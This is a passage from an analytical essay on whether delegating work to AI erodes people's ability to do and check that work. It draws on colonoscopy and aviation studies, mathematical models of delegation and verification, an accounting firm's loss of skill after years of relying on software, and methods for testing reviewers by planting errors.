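The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they were using AI. Their later rate also looked higher than their first, but the difference disappeared once Pedersen and his co-authors adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

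The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would fit an explanation based on attention. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the system than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

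The two results are also statistically compatible. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but its interval extends to 0.89. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent remains possible.

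Other studies count against a general loss of skill. According to Pedersen and his co-authors, Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that detection without AI held up over three years, although doctors might have improved for other reasons in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, evaluated six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The group was very small, but the result suggests that a tool can teach skills as well as replace practice. Together, the colonoscopy studies are a reason to monitor doctors who use AI, but they don't establish that AI erodes expert skill within months.

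A decline in skill is hard to detect in one person. Each Polish doctor performed about 42 colonoscopies in the first period, and at the average rate would have found adenomas in 12 patients. The reported fall in that rate, from 28 to 22 per cent, would reduce this to nine or ten, but chance could easily produce a change of three. To have a good chance of detecting a fall of that size, a hospital would need about 800 examinations in each period. Real errors may take years to reveal a decline, which is why the law firm in the earlier example planted an omission in most of its test contracts.

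### How much practice is enough

Aviation regulators have responded to worries about manual flying skills mainly with advice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published similar recommendations. Neither is binding, unlike the American rule requiring three takeoffs and landings in 90 days. But a pilot could satisfy even that rule without practising the skills that Casner's team found weakest, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

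There is little evidence on whether the advice has worked. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2016 that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. Without that information, the agency can't tell whether its advice has changed what pilots do, or whether they fly better as a result. The best evidence that practice helps is still the difference between short-haul and long-haul pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommended giving long-haul crews extra training or letting them fly short-haul routes as well, but did not test either remedy.

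Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was impractical, having them practise on a simulator. She thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. The law firm could use old contracts with known omissions as its simulator, but they would prepare a lawyer only for the kinds of mistake the firm has seen before.

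People who work on AI have made similar proposals. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving people some tasks so that they remain able to judge the work they delegate. They also classify tasks by how easily someone can undo the effects, which could help decide which tasks to give people. A lawyer who is out of practice can safely draft a contract that a colleague will review before anyone signs it, but she shouldn't practise on a filing she can't withdraw. Tsim and her co-authors would reserve some medical tasks for trainees to learn with human experts and without AI, and the technology news site The Decoder reports that experts responding to the Polish study called for regular practice without AI. None of these recommendations comes with a measurement of how much skill the practice would save.

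Research on skill decay gives only a rough idea of how much practice is needed to maintain a skill. Tatel and Ackerman list occasional opportunities to perform a task among the factors that may change the rate of loss, but their monthly rates can't be used to set a practice schedule for someone who still does the task now and then. A firm that wants a specific figure will probably have to work it out for itself.

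The firm could do this by extending the earlier test. Suppose that delegating a contract saves five hours, as it did for the lawyer at first. Each contract she drafts for practice then takes five hours longer than delegating it would. If she handles 40 contracts a year, drafting one in ten adds 20 hours and drafting one in four adds 50. The firm could randomly assign lawyers to these two schedules and give both groups the same unaided test every six months, since Tatel and Ackerman's figures suggest that a year may be too long to wait.

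If the groups keep finding the same number of omissions, the less frequent schedule may be enough, although with only ten lawyers per group, the firm could miss a modest difference. The kind of work they practise also matters. A lawyer who drafts four routine leases a year may keep up her typing and standard wording but gets little practice deciding which clauses an unusual sale needs.

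## Working out whether delegation will reinforce itself

A practice schedule fixes how much work a lawyer delegates. Without one, a lawyer whose skills are fading has to decide what to do as checking gets harder. She might check less and delegate more, as the loop's fourth claim predicts, or she might stop using AI drafts and write her own again. Two mathematical models help show which is more likely. One includes checking but treats skill as fixed, and the other lets skill change but leaves out checking.

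### A worker who can do the task, check it or skip the check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it and accept the result unchecked. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Because she is an employee as well as the AI system's principal, she weighs her own rewards and effort, not her employer's.

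Two numbers describe her ability. Her checking reliability, α (alpha), determines how many errors she catches for a given amount of effort. Her efficiency, β (beta), determines how much effort she needs to do the task by hand. They correspond roughly to her skill at checking the work and her skill at doing it.

The paper's default settings are illustrative, not measured. A correct result is worth 8 to the worker and a wrong one costs her 6. She gets the task right 75 per cent of the time by hand, and the AI system gets it right 65 per cent of the time. Working by hand costs her 5 × (1 − β) in effort, and using the AI system costs nothing. If she checks, she chooses an effort s between 0 and 1, which costs her s. Her chance of catching an error is then:

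chance of catching an error = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs)

More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. She keeps checking until a little more effort would cost more than it gained. That point depends on K, the amount she would gain if she could catch every error for free:

K = 0.35 × (10.5 − cost of working by hand)

best effort = √(K ÷ 2α) − 1 ÷ 2α

The 0.35 is the chance that the AI system is wrong. The 10.5 is her average gain from redoing the task, before subtracting the work involved, because she succeeds 75 per cent of the time and each success is worth 14 more than a failure. If the formula gives a negative number, she does best not to check at all.

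The worked results below come from applying these formulas. The paper gives the formulas and one of the thresholds, 0.72, but not the rest.

Take a worker with α = 1 and β = 0.9, who is good at both checking and doing. Working by hand reduces her payoff by 0.5, so her average payoff is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 4. If she delegates and doesn't check, it is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. If she delegates and checks, her best level of checking effort is about 0.82, which catches 62 per cent of the AI system's errors. She then redoes those tasks and gets three-quarters of them right. This raises the share of correct results from 65 to 81 per cent, and her average payoff is about 4.45 after subtracting the effort of checking and redoing. Delegating and checking is her best choice, and it also produces better work than she could do alone.

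### When the work comes back

Suppose only her checking reliability falls. At α = 0.6 she still delegates, but she catches 51 per cent of the errors and gets 78 per cent of the tasks right. Below about 0.59, checking takes so much effort for so little gain that she does better doing the tasks by hand, so she stops delegating and her success rate settles at 75 per cent.

This is the opposite of what the fourth claim predicts. Because checking became harder, the worker went back to doing the work herself, and the practice might restore her skill. The loop continues only if something also makes working by hand unattractive.

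A fall in the worker's efficiency, β, does this. Once β is below 0.72, the manual cost of the task exceeds 1.4, and even unchecked delegation beats working by hand. At β = 0.4 the manual cost is 3, so she gets 1.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from accepting the AI system's output unread. If her checking reliability, α, now falls, she checks less instead of taking the work back, and once α drops below about 0.19 she stops checking.

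| Checking reliability (α) | Efficiency (β) | Worker's best choice | AI errors caught | Tasks done correctly |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | Delegate and check | 62% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Delegate and check | 51% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Work by hand | – | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | Delegate and check | 56% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Delegate and check | 20% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Delegate without checking | 0% | 65% |

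Delegation therefore reinforces itself only if the principal's skill at doing the work fades along with her skill at checking it. The lawyer whose drafting time rose from ten hours to fifteen was in this position. A principal can assess her own case by asking what she would do if checking became twice as hard. If she could comfortably do the work herself, she could stop delegating it.

The fifth row of the table describes a worker who still checks the work but gets fewer tasks right than she would by hand. An employer who only asked whether she checked would miss this problem. With β at 0.4, it occurs whenever α is between about 0.19 and 0.5.

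The paper emphasises how suddenly a worker can switch from delegation to manual work. At β = 0.9, she delegates every task when α is 0.60 and none when it is 0.58. Her payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share she delegates, so delegating either everything or nothing is always best. Her checking effort gives no warning of the switch, because it is slightly higher just before she stops delegating than it was at α = 1. The move from checked to unchecked delegation is smoother, because her effort falls to zero as α approaches the threshold. The switch to manual work also becomes more gradual if the model includes a small extra cost that grows with the share she delegates, or tasks of varying difficulty. Real workers probably face both, so an abrupt change is less likely than the basic model suggests.

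### What keeps the work from coming back

In this model, a less efficient worker takes more effort to do the task but still gets it right 75 per cent of the time. Research on skill decay suggests that this is too optimistic, because accuracy fades faster than speed. By the same arithmetic, if a worker with β = 0.9 stayed just as fast but her success rate by hand fell below about 69 per cent, unchecked delegation would be better for her than working by hand. A lawyer could therefore lose the incentive to go back to working by hand without any drop in speed to warn her.

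She might also lack the time. Huang and colleagues consider a worker whose budget of time or attention is limited to 0.6. Only someone whose efficiency is at least 0.88 can do every task by hand within that budget. A worker at 0.8 would need a budget of 1, so she would have to delegate some of the work however badly she checked it. A law firm that cuts staff because AI drafting is fast may put its remaining lawyers in this position. They may still know how to draft but lack the time to take the work back.

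A mistaken belief about the AI system can have the same effect. Consider a worker with β = 0.8 who can't usefully check. If she knows that the system is right 65 per cent of the time, she works by hand, because her payoff is 3.5 by hand and 3.1 if she delegates. If she believes that it is right 70 per cent of the time, she expects a payoff of 3.8 from delegating, so she delegates. Overestimating the system by only five percentage points lowers her actual success rate from 75 to 65 per cent. This is a serious problem for the loop's critics, because a reviewer who misses errors is likely to overestimate how often the system is right.

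Even a real improvement in the AI system can make results worse. If its success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, the same worker switches to delegating, and the share of correct results falls from 75 to 70 per cent. Her choice is sensible for her, because she saves more in effort than she loses in rewards.

Delegation that benefits the worker may hurt her employer. In the default settings, the employer gains 14 from a correct result, loses 12 from a wrong one, and bears only 30 per cent of the worker's effort costs. When the worker with β = 0.4 stops working by hand and delegates without checking, her payoff rises from 1.5 to 3.1 while the employer's falls from 6.6 to 4.9, even though nobody is careless or deceived. The employer could pay for checking directly if it could observe how much each worker did. The paper's example reward of 0.2 per unit of effort moves the point at which this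 worker stops checking from α = 0.19 to about 0.15. The reward would help workers close to the threshold but not those far below it.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician matched expert labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7 per cent of cases when working alone and 39.5 per cent with the AI system's output. The system alone did so in 36.8 per cent. From these figures and the time taken, they infer that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the system's errors and would do better to work alone. But the gap between working alone and working with AI is two cases. The researchers also removed cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI reading, because they assume in the model that checkers never do this. They present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not as evidence that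 the model is right.

The model's main limitation here is that it covers a single task. It takes checking reliability as given and leaves out learning and loss of skill. Lowering α and β by hand, as in the examples above, shows what a worker would do at each level of skill, but not whether her choices would bring her to that level.

### How a small difference can grow

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, by two of the same researchers, follows a person through a long series of similar tasks. Her skill at doing the task unaided is θ (theta), which runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks she delegates. Each changes in response to the other:

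rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning from practice, which is large when she does many tasks herself and has much left to learn. The term Δpθ is the loss from lack of practice, which is large when she delegates a lot and has much to forget. The decay rate, Δ (delta), sets how strongly delegation erodes skill compared with how strongly practice builds it.

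In the second equation, θₐ is the AI system's skill. The model measures poor performance as the square of the distance from perfect skill, so (1 − θ)² is her shortfall and (1 − θₐ)² is the system's. She delegates more when her shortfall is larger and less when the system's is. The number κ (kappa) sets how quickly she responds. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1 and slow their changes near either end.

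Suppose that her skill is 0.5, she delegates 20 per cent of her tasks, and the decay rate is 2. The bracket in the first equation is 0.8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is positive, so her skill is rising. If the AI system's skill is also 0.5, the second bracket is zero and her delegation holds steady for now. Once she is better than the system, she delegates less, which gives her more practice and raises her skill further.

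Over the long run, nearly everyone in this model ends up in one of two states. Either they approach perfect skill and delegate nothing, or they lose all their skill and delegate everything. Between these lies a balance point at which neither quantity changes. There the person is exactly as skilled as the AI system, and the share she delegates is:

p = (1 − θₐ) ÷ (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

Mathematicians call this kind of balance point a saddle. A person there stays put only until something disturbs the balance. The tipping threshold is a line through the saddle that gives, for each level of skill, the share of delegation above which a person slides towards low skill. The line never falls as skill rises, so beginners can tip after delegating very little, but even a highly skilled person will tip if she delegates enough.

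A better AI system lowers this line. With a decay rate of 2, the balance point is at one-third delegation for a system with skill 0.5 and at one-ninth for a system with skill 0.8. The person who delegates 20 per cent of her tasks was safely below the line with the weaker system. With the stronger one, the line at her skill level is at most one-ninth, so she is above it and heading for the low-skill state.

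An early test would not show this, because her skill is still rising. It depends on her practice, which hasn't changed yet. But her shortfall is now 0.25 and the system's is 0.04, so she is delegating more and more. Once the share she delegates passes about a third, her skill begins to fall. A firm that tested its lawyers shortly after introducing a better AI system might conclude that the system had not harmed them. The trend in how much they delegate would be a better warning than their first test scores.

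The decision to delegate more when the system does better is what creates the two end states. If something fixes the share she delegates, her skill settles at a single level wherever it started:

long-run skill = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)

A lawyer who delegates 20 per cent of the work would keep a skill of two-thirds at a decay rate of 2, however good the AI system is. This supports setting a practice schedule instead of letting lawyers delegate whenever the system looks better. How much practice is enough depends on the decay rate. A lawyer who drafts one contract in four would keep a skill of only 0.14 at a decay rate of 2, but 0.77 at a decay rate of 0.1. The value of 2 is the paper's default for its illustrations, and nobody has measured the right one for drafting contracts.

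Adding a penalty to each delegated task also moves the tipping point. If the extra penalty were 0.21, the system with skill 0.8 would have a total penalty of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, equal to the shortfall of a system with skill 0.5. People would then have no more reason to delegate to it than to the weaker system, and the tipping point would return to one-third. A compulsory check adds this kind of penalty. As in the first model, burdensome checking can slow the loop, but only if people can't skip it.

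### Estimating the tipping point from data

The paper explains how a researcher could estimate these quantities for a real person. The researcher would estimate the AI system's skill as 1 minus the square root of its average error score on similar tasks, so a score of 0.04 gives a skill of 0.8. They would find the share delegated by counting.

The person's own skill is harder to measure, because she might keep the easy tasks and delegate the difficult ones, which would make her unaided work look better than it should. The researcher therefore needs to pick some tasks at random and have her do them without AI. These tasks work like the test contracts the law firm used to look for fading skill.

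The remaining two numbers, Δ and κ, come from changes between one period and the next. If her skill rises by less than the first equation predicts from practice, or falls, the difference gives an estimate of Δ. The estimate of κ comes from how much her delegation increased when the AI system outperformed her by a given amount.

In the paper's made-up example, a person does 50 tasks in each of four periods. Her delegation rises from 20 to 38 per cent while her skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The calculation gives a decay rate of about 2.4 and a κ of about 4.6. With an AI skill of 0.8, the balance point is just under 10 per cent delegation. She was already delegating twice that in the first period, so on these estimates she started above the balance point.

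Real data would be less tidy. Four periods give only three changes for estimating the decay rate, and her skill might fall because the tasks got harder or she was busy with something else. A law firm would learn more by combining results from many lawyers and comparing them with colleagues who kept a fixed practice schedule. Even then, it should treat the tipping point as a rough range, not as a limit on how much it can safely delegate.

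The model predicts that people who start on opposite sides of the estimated line will drift apart, both in how much they delegate and in how well they work unaided. Delaying access to AI or requiring some independent work should change the outcome for people near the line, and a better AI system should lower the line. Finding no relationship between people's starting positions and their later unaided performance would count strongly against the model.

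### What happens without reliable feedback

In the second model, everyone gets accurate feedback because an outside evaluator, such as a teacher or a benchmark, scores each piece of work against a fixed standard, whether the person or the AI system did it. This is reasonable for a student whose work is marked by an exam board, but it fits poorly for someone who delegates work and has lost the ability to check it, because she would need that ability to score the work herself.

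In one variation of the model, the person decides how much to delegate based on how skilled she believes the AI system is, while the results depend on its real skill. Suppose the system's skill is 0.5, hers is 0.6, and she delegates 20 per cent of her tasks. With accurate feedback, she would notice that she was better than the system and gradually take the work back. If she believes its skill is 0.8, she delegates more instead, and with a decay rate of 2 she ends in the low-skill state.

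The variation keeps her mistaken belief constant. In practice, her error might grow as her checking got worse, which would make the loop stronger than in the published model. But someone who underestimates the AI system, or overestimates herself, delegates less than the evidence justifies and so keeps more of her skill.

The model also assumes that a person who never uses AI eventually approaches perfect skill, while the AI system always falls a little short of it. This is too optimistic about human ability. The paper uses this assumption to prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the system will gain from delegating at first but later do worse than if she had worked alone. That conclusion doesn't follow for tasks where AI is better than any human can become.

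Suppose that nobody can get beyond a skill of 0.7 and the AI system's skill is 0.8. Working alone never produces better results than delegating, so the person always has a reason to delegate more, and the high-skill end state disappears. The paper reaches a similar result as the system's skill approaches 1, where the tipping point for a person of any given skill falls towards zero delegation. Delegating everything now gives better work than the person could have done unaided, so an evaluator who scored only the results would see no decline. But the person loses the ability to recognise the errors that the system still makes, and the paper's model has no term for that loss.

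If people in the paper's model also learn from the AI system's work, the low-skill end state rises above zero. With an AI skill of 0.8, a decay rate of 2 and a learning strength of 1, a person who delegates everything settles at a skill of about 0.27. That fits the idea that trainee doctors can learn from a good tool, but in the model, learning doesn't remove the low-skill state as long as some decay remains. Learning also pulls experts who are better than the AI system down towards its level.

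Neither model contains the full argument, and the second leaves checking to future work. To combine them, one would let α and β fall with disuse and see whether the worker first entered the region where she stops checking or the region where she takes the work back. The answer would depend on which skill faded faster, and no general result establishes which does.

### Looking for the loop in real behaviour

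Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, come closer to observing the cycle, because they returned to the same population three times over about six months. They surveyed students and academic staff at a German campus about how they used AI, and gave them four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to an optimisation with several constraints. Participants could use ChatGPT, and those who did said whether they thought their answer was correct and whether they could prove it.

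The share of participants who said they used AI every day rose from 52.4 per cent in the first survey to 95.7 per cent in the third. The share who said they thought first, then searched the internet, then asked ChatGPT and worked further on the answer rose from 14.3 to 39.1 per cent. Accuracy fell from 95.2 per cent on the easiest problem to 47.8 per cent on the hardest, where people's belief that their answers were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Their confidence that they could prove those answers was 13.8 points lower than their belief that the answers were right.

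These results suggest that people can rely on AI for answers they know they couldn't defend, but the results don't show that relying on it made people worse at checking. Accuracy dropped between easy and hard problems, not between the first survey and the last, and harder problems would lower accuracy in any group. Participants could also use ChatGPT, so their answers don't measure what they could do without it. Their confidence in proving an answer reflects their own opinion of their checking skill, which may not match their actual skill.

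The samples were small and changed between surveys. The first survey had 21 participants, the second 36 and the third 23, so at least 15 people in the second were new and at least 13 of its participants missed the third. The researchers recruited whoever was willing to take part, had no comparison group, and did not test statistically whether the changes could be due to chance. The rise in daily use was from 11 of 21 participants to 22 of 23. Some of it may reflect who answered, and some may reflect ChatGPT's growing popularity everywhere. Hümmer and colleagues call the study exploratory and say that six months is too short to establish the long-term effects on skills.

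One result fits the idea that people delegate less when they can't easily judge the work. In the third survey, 74 per cent said they consulted AI on difficult problems, but only 48 per cent said they did so on complex ones. The researchers had expected this because they thought AI was better suited to hard but well-defined problems than to those that required judgement about context. This pattern fits the worker who returns to manual work better than the one who stops checking. But the survey compared types of problem at a single point in time, and people might have found AI less useful for the complex ones.

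The law firm could look for the whole loop by extending its randomised test over several years and testing drafting as well as reviewing. It would let half of its lawyers choose how much to delegate and fix the share for the rest. If the loop is operating, the lawyers who can choose should delegate more after their checking scores fall. If the tendency to return to manual work is stronger, they should delegate less, and their scores should begin to recover.

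## Noticing when checks have stopped catching errors

Few firms have test scores like these. Most see only the finished work, which stays good while the agent is reliable, whether or not the checker could catch a fault. Suppose a program prepares 600 tax reports a year for an accounting firm and gets 12 of them wrong. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors, about one wrong report reaches a client, and 99.8 per cent of the reports leaving the firm are correct. If she catches only 40 per cent, about seven get through, but 98.8 per cent of the reports are still correct, so clients would struggle to notice the difference.

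They would notice the drop in the reviewer's catch rate if the program got worse. Suppose a change in tax law raises the number of wrong reports to 60. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, six reach clients, but if the reviewer catches 40 per cent, 36 do. Until then, the reviewer would have been finding fewer errors, which could have looked like an improvement in the program.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

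*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees that discovered how much its accountants had forgotten only when it got rid of the software they relied on. The researchers had gone there to ask about automation in general, but three experienced accountants told them they were struggling to do by hand what software had done for years. The researchers made this the subject of their study and held 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 worked at the firm, two at the company that sold the software, and one at the national association of accounting firms.

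The work was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Accountants depreciate these assets, which means they spread the cost over several years. In this country, a company's accounts and its tax return follow different depreciation rules, so someone has to track the gap between the two figures. Otherwise, the gap can grow for years and become very hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and people learn the work mainly by doing it.

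In 2008 the firm bought software that did nearly all of the work. The accountants entered what each asset had cost and chose a depreciation method, and the software produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed. It also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. As a precaution, the firm appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others. The software also had a function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely used it.

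Seven years later, managers replaced the software because they wanted one accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to work in Excel. The colleague responsible for training was unhappy with the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, which the old software had done automatically. One accountant said they hadn't known they needed to do it. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software company to correct the reports.

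Rinta-Kahila and colleagues identify three parts of the job that had slipped while the software was working well:

| What slipped | What it had involved | What happened with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the activity | Carrying out or supervising the calculations and tracking differences over time | Accountants stopped thinking about how the software reached its figures |
| Upkeep of competence | Following changes in tax law and learning to interpret them | One accountant often stopped listening during internal training |
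| Assessment of output | Checking that reports were correct before sending them | Accountants sent reports without examining them and pasted in the suggested answers |

Because skill is hard to measure, the researchers suggest that managers watch for these changes as warning signs. A manager could ask a reviewer to explain where a figure came from. When the director of the accounting unit did this after the system change, one accountant said that the numbers came from the software's report.

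The researchers summarised the process in a diagram based on a pattern called "shifting the burden", which they took from the management writer Peter Senge. In their example, a tired person can improve her sleep or drink coffee. Coffee works immediately, but it draws attention away from the lack of sleep, and she comes to depend on it.

At the accounting firm, work on fixed assets was slow and difficult. Accountants could make it easier by doing it attentively until they became good at it, or by relying on the software, which helped immediately. Those who relied on the software became complacent and assumed all was well without knowing whether it was. They paid less attention and lost skill, which made the work harder to do by hand and gave them more reason to rely on the software. Managers fell into a similar cycle. The software improved the firm's performance, so they saw no need to enforce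 training, and the accountants' skills declined further.

This diagram closely resembles the loop, but the interviews support some of its links better than others. The accountants came to rely more on the software, but they said this was because it kept working, not because they had noticed the task getting harder. Managers ended the cycle for reasons unrelated to skill. The case is therefore good evidence that people can lose the ability to check work without noticing, but much weaker evidence that the loss itself leads them to delegate more.

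Nobody tested the accountants before or during the years with the software, so the evidence is mostly people's memories. Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Two of the accountants had joined the department at about the time the software arrived and had never fully mastered the difficult cases, so some of the apparent loss was a failure to learn. It is also uncertain how long the firm used the software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier account of the same case, that it was more than a decade.

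The accountants did recover. They worked out the old software's methods from past client files, studied the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. Managers made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to drop the software, their skills were clearly improving.

### Lost skill and lost attention

The accountants had stopped examining the reports, and when they lost the software, they couldn't do the work either. Reviewers can also stop paying attention without losing any skill. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults using a simple flight simulation. Each person kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel, while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted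 from its normal position. The program corrected most of these faults. When it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

For some people, the program caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. The people whose program varied were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose program was constant caught far fewer, and it made no difference whether that program caught 14 or 9. Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they monitored the gauges without the program, so a difference in skill can't explain the gap. The researchers had also warned everyone that the program would sometimes fail.

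Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern in two experiments with a total of 40 people. When the program's reliability stayed constant, people became much worse at detecting the faults it missed after about 20 minutes, which is too soon for them to have lost the ability to read a gauge. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught these faults very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. Competition from other tasks therefore seems to have been an important part of the problem.

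Another experiment in the 1992 report also separated attention from skill. People did three tasks by hand, handed one of them to a program for ten minutes, and then took it back. While the program was in charge, it occasionally behaved oddly. People reported noticing half of these lapses in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the gauge task, and a quarter in the fuel task. They had to report them from memory, so they may have noticed more at the time. But the researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people took the tasks back.

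These were short sessions on a desktop computer, and a program that misses two faults in 16 is far less reliable than the accounting software seemed to be. The researchers suggested that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is 99 per cent reliable or better, but they didn't test this. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues review later studies, in healthcare and other fields, that describe a related tendency called automation bias, in which people favour a system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer can therefore look at the evidence and still let an error through.

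The remedy depends on which problem a reviewer has. The people in the experiments could already read the gauges, so more practice would probably have helped them little. Fewer competing tasks might have helped more.

### Four ways to test a checker

The most direct test is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches. The researchers in the gauge experiment used this method, scripting every fault themselves. In an accounting firm, someone who knows the subject well would take correct reports, put one error in each, and mix them with the reviewer's normal work. The errors should resemble those the program might make, including missing steps and wrong figures. The firm also needs a list of the planted errors so it can remove them before any report goes to a client.

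Planting errors can change how people work. In the gauge experiment, people watched more carefully when the program's reliability varied, so planting more errors in some weeks than in others might help keep reviewers alert. But the firm shouldn't plant too many, because a reviewer who expects errors may catch more than she usually would. The test also covers only errors that someone thought to plant, so it wouldn't include a missing depreciation difference if everyone at the firm had forgotten about them.

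Repeating the work independently can reveal errors of this kind. A qualified person, preferably from outside the firm, prepares a sample of reports from the original records without seeing the program's version. If this uncovers ten errors in the program's reports and the reviewer had flagged six, her catch rate is about 60 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because both people will have missed some errors that are hard to spot.

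Measuring a catch rate by redoing reports takes a lot of work. If the program gets 2 per cent of reports wrong, the firm would need to redo about 500 to find ten errors, and a sample of 30 would have a 55 per cent chance of containing none. A small sample is more useful for finding a mistake that affects many reports, such as a step everyone has stopped doing.

It takes much less work to compare the time spent on each review with the time a real check takes. In the earlier example, a careful check of a contract took the lawyer four hours. If the firm's records show that she now approves most contracts within 40 minutes, she has almost certainly stopped doing the full check. A four-hour review is weaker evidence that she still catches errors, since she might read carefully without noticing what is missing.

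The firm can also test how well people work without the tool. Once a year, the accountants could have prepared one client's fixed-asset report by hand and compared it with the software's version. This test would have been convenient because the software supplied the answers. It might well have exposed the forgotten step while the firm could still correct it without upsetting clients. A match wouldn't prove that both reports were right, but the accountants could investigate any difference.

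Reviewers' opinions of their own ability are a poor substitute for these tests, because people who no longer attempt a task have little chance to discover that they can't do it. One of the accountants told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that she had "no worries whatsoever" while the software was in use. Her team leader, who had years of experience with fixed assets, said that the firm had not recognised that it could lose the skill.

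### How many errors to plant

Suppose the accounting firm is satisfied with a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors but would retrain one who catches 70 per cent. It sets a pass mark between the two. Luck can still make a good reviewer fail or a poor one pass. The chances below assume that the planted errors are equally hard to spot and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another.

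| Errors planted | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 90% reviewer fails | Chance that a 70% reviewer passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 30 | 25 | 7% | 8% |
| 40 | 33 | 4% | 6% |

Ten errors are too few to test a reviewer, because one who catches only 70 per cent would pass more than a third of the time. With 30 errors, the chance of passing that reviewer and the chance of failing a good one are each below one in ten. With 40, each is about one in twenty.

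The firm could reach 30 errors by planting three a month for ten months. At 12 real errors a year, reaching 30 would take two and a half years, and the firm would know only about the ones that somebody found. It should also record how often the reviewer objects to correct reports.

Suppose she catches 22 of the 30. This is below the pass mark of 25, so the firm has good reason to act. Her score is 73 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 86 per cent, so the firm can't tell exactly how good she is. If her true rate is 70 per cent, she will miss three or four of the program's 12 wrong reports each year, compared with about one if it is 90 per cent.

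The firm then needs to find out why she missed the other eight. It could give her a new set of reports with 30 planted errors, tell her it is a test, and free her from other work while she does it. If she now catches 28, she probably has the skill but isn't attentive enough on an ordinary day. If she catches about 22 again, she probably needs practice or training. If six of the eight errors she missed involved depreciation differences, the firm knows what to teach her first.

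Showing that someone has got worse takes more planted errors, because luck affects both the earlier and later scores. The firm would need to plant about 62 errors in each round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 70 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Testing is also harder when each check takes a long time. Reviewing 30 contracts at four hours each would take the lawyer 120 hours. Her firm could instead plant six errors for each of five lawyers, but the combined result might hide one poor reviewer. Or it could give her a one-page summary of each deal and a list of the clauses in the draft, and ask what is missing. If each took 20 minutes, all 30 would take ten hours. This would show whether she knows which clauses a sale needs, but not whether she would notice a badly worded one.

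### What European law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it.

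Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The people in the gauge experiment knew that the program could fail and that they had to watch for its mistakes, and many still missed them.

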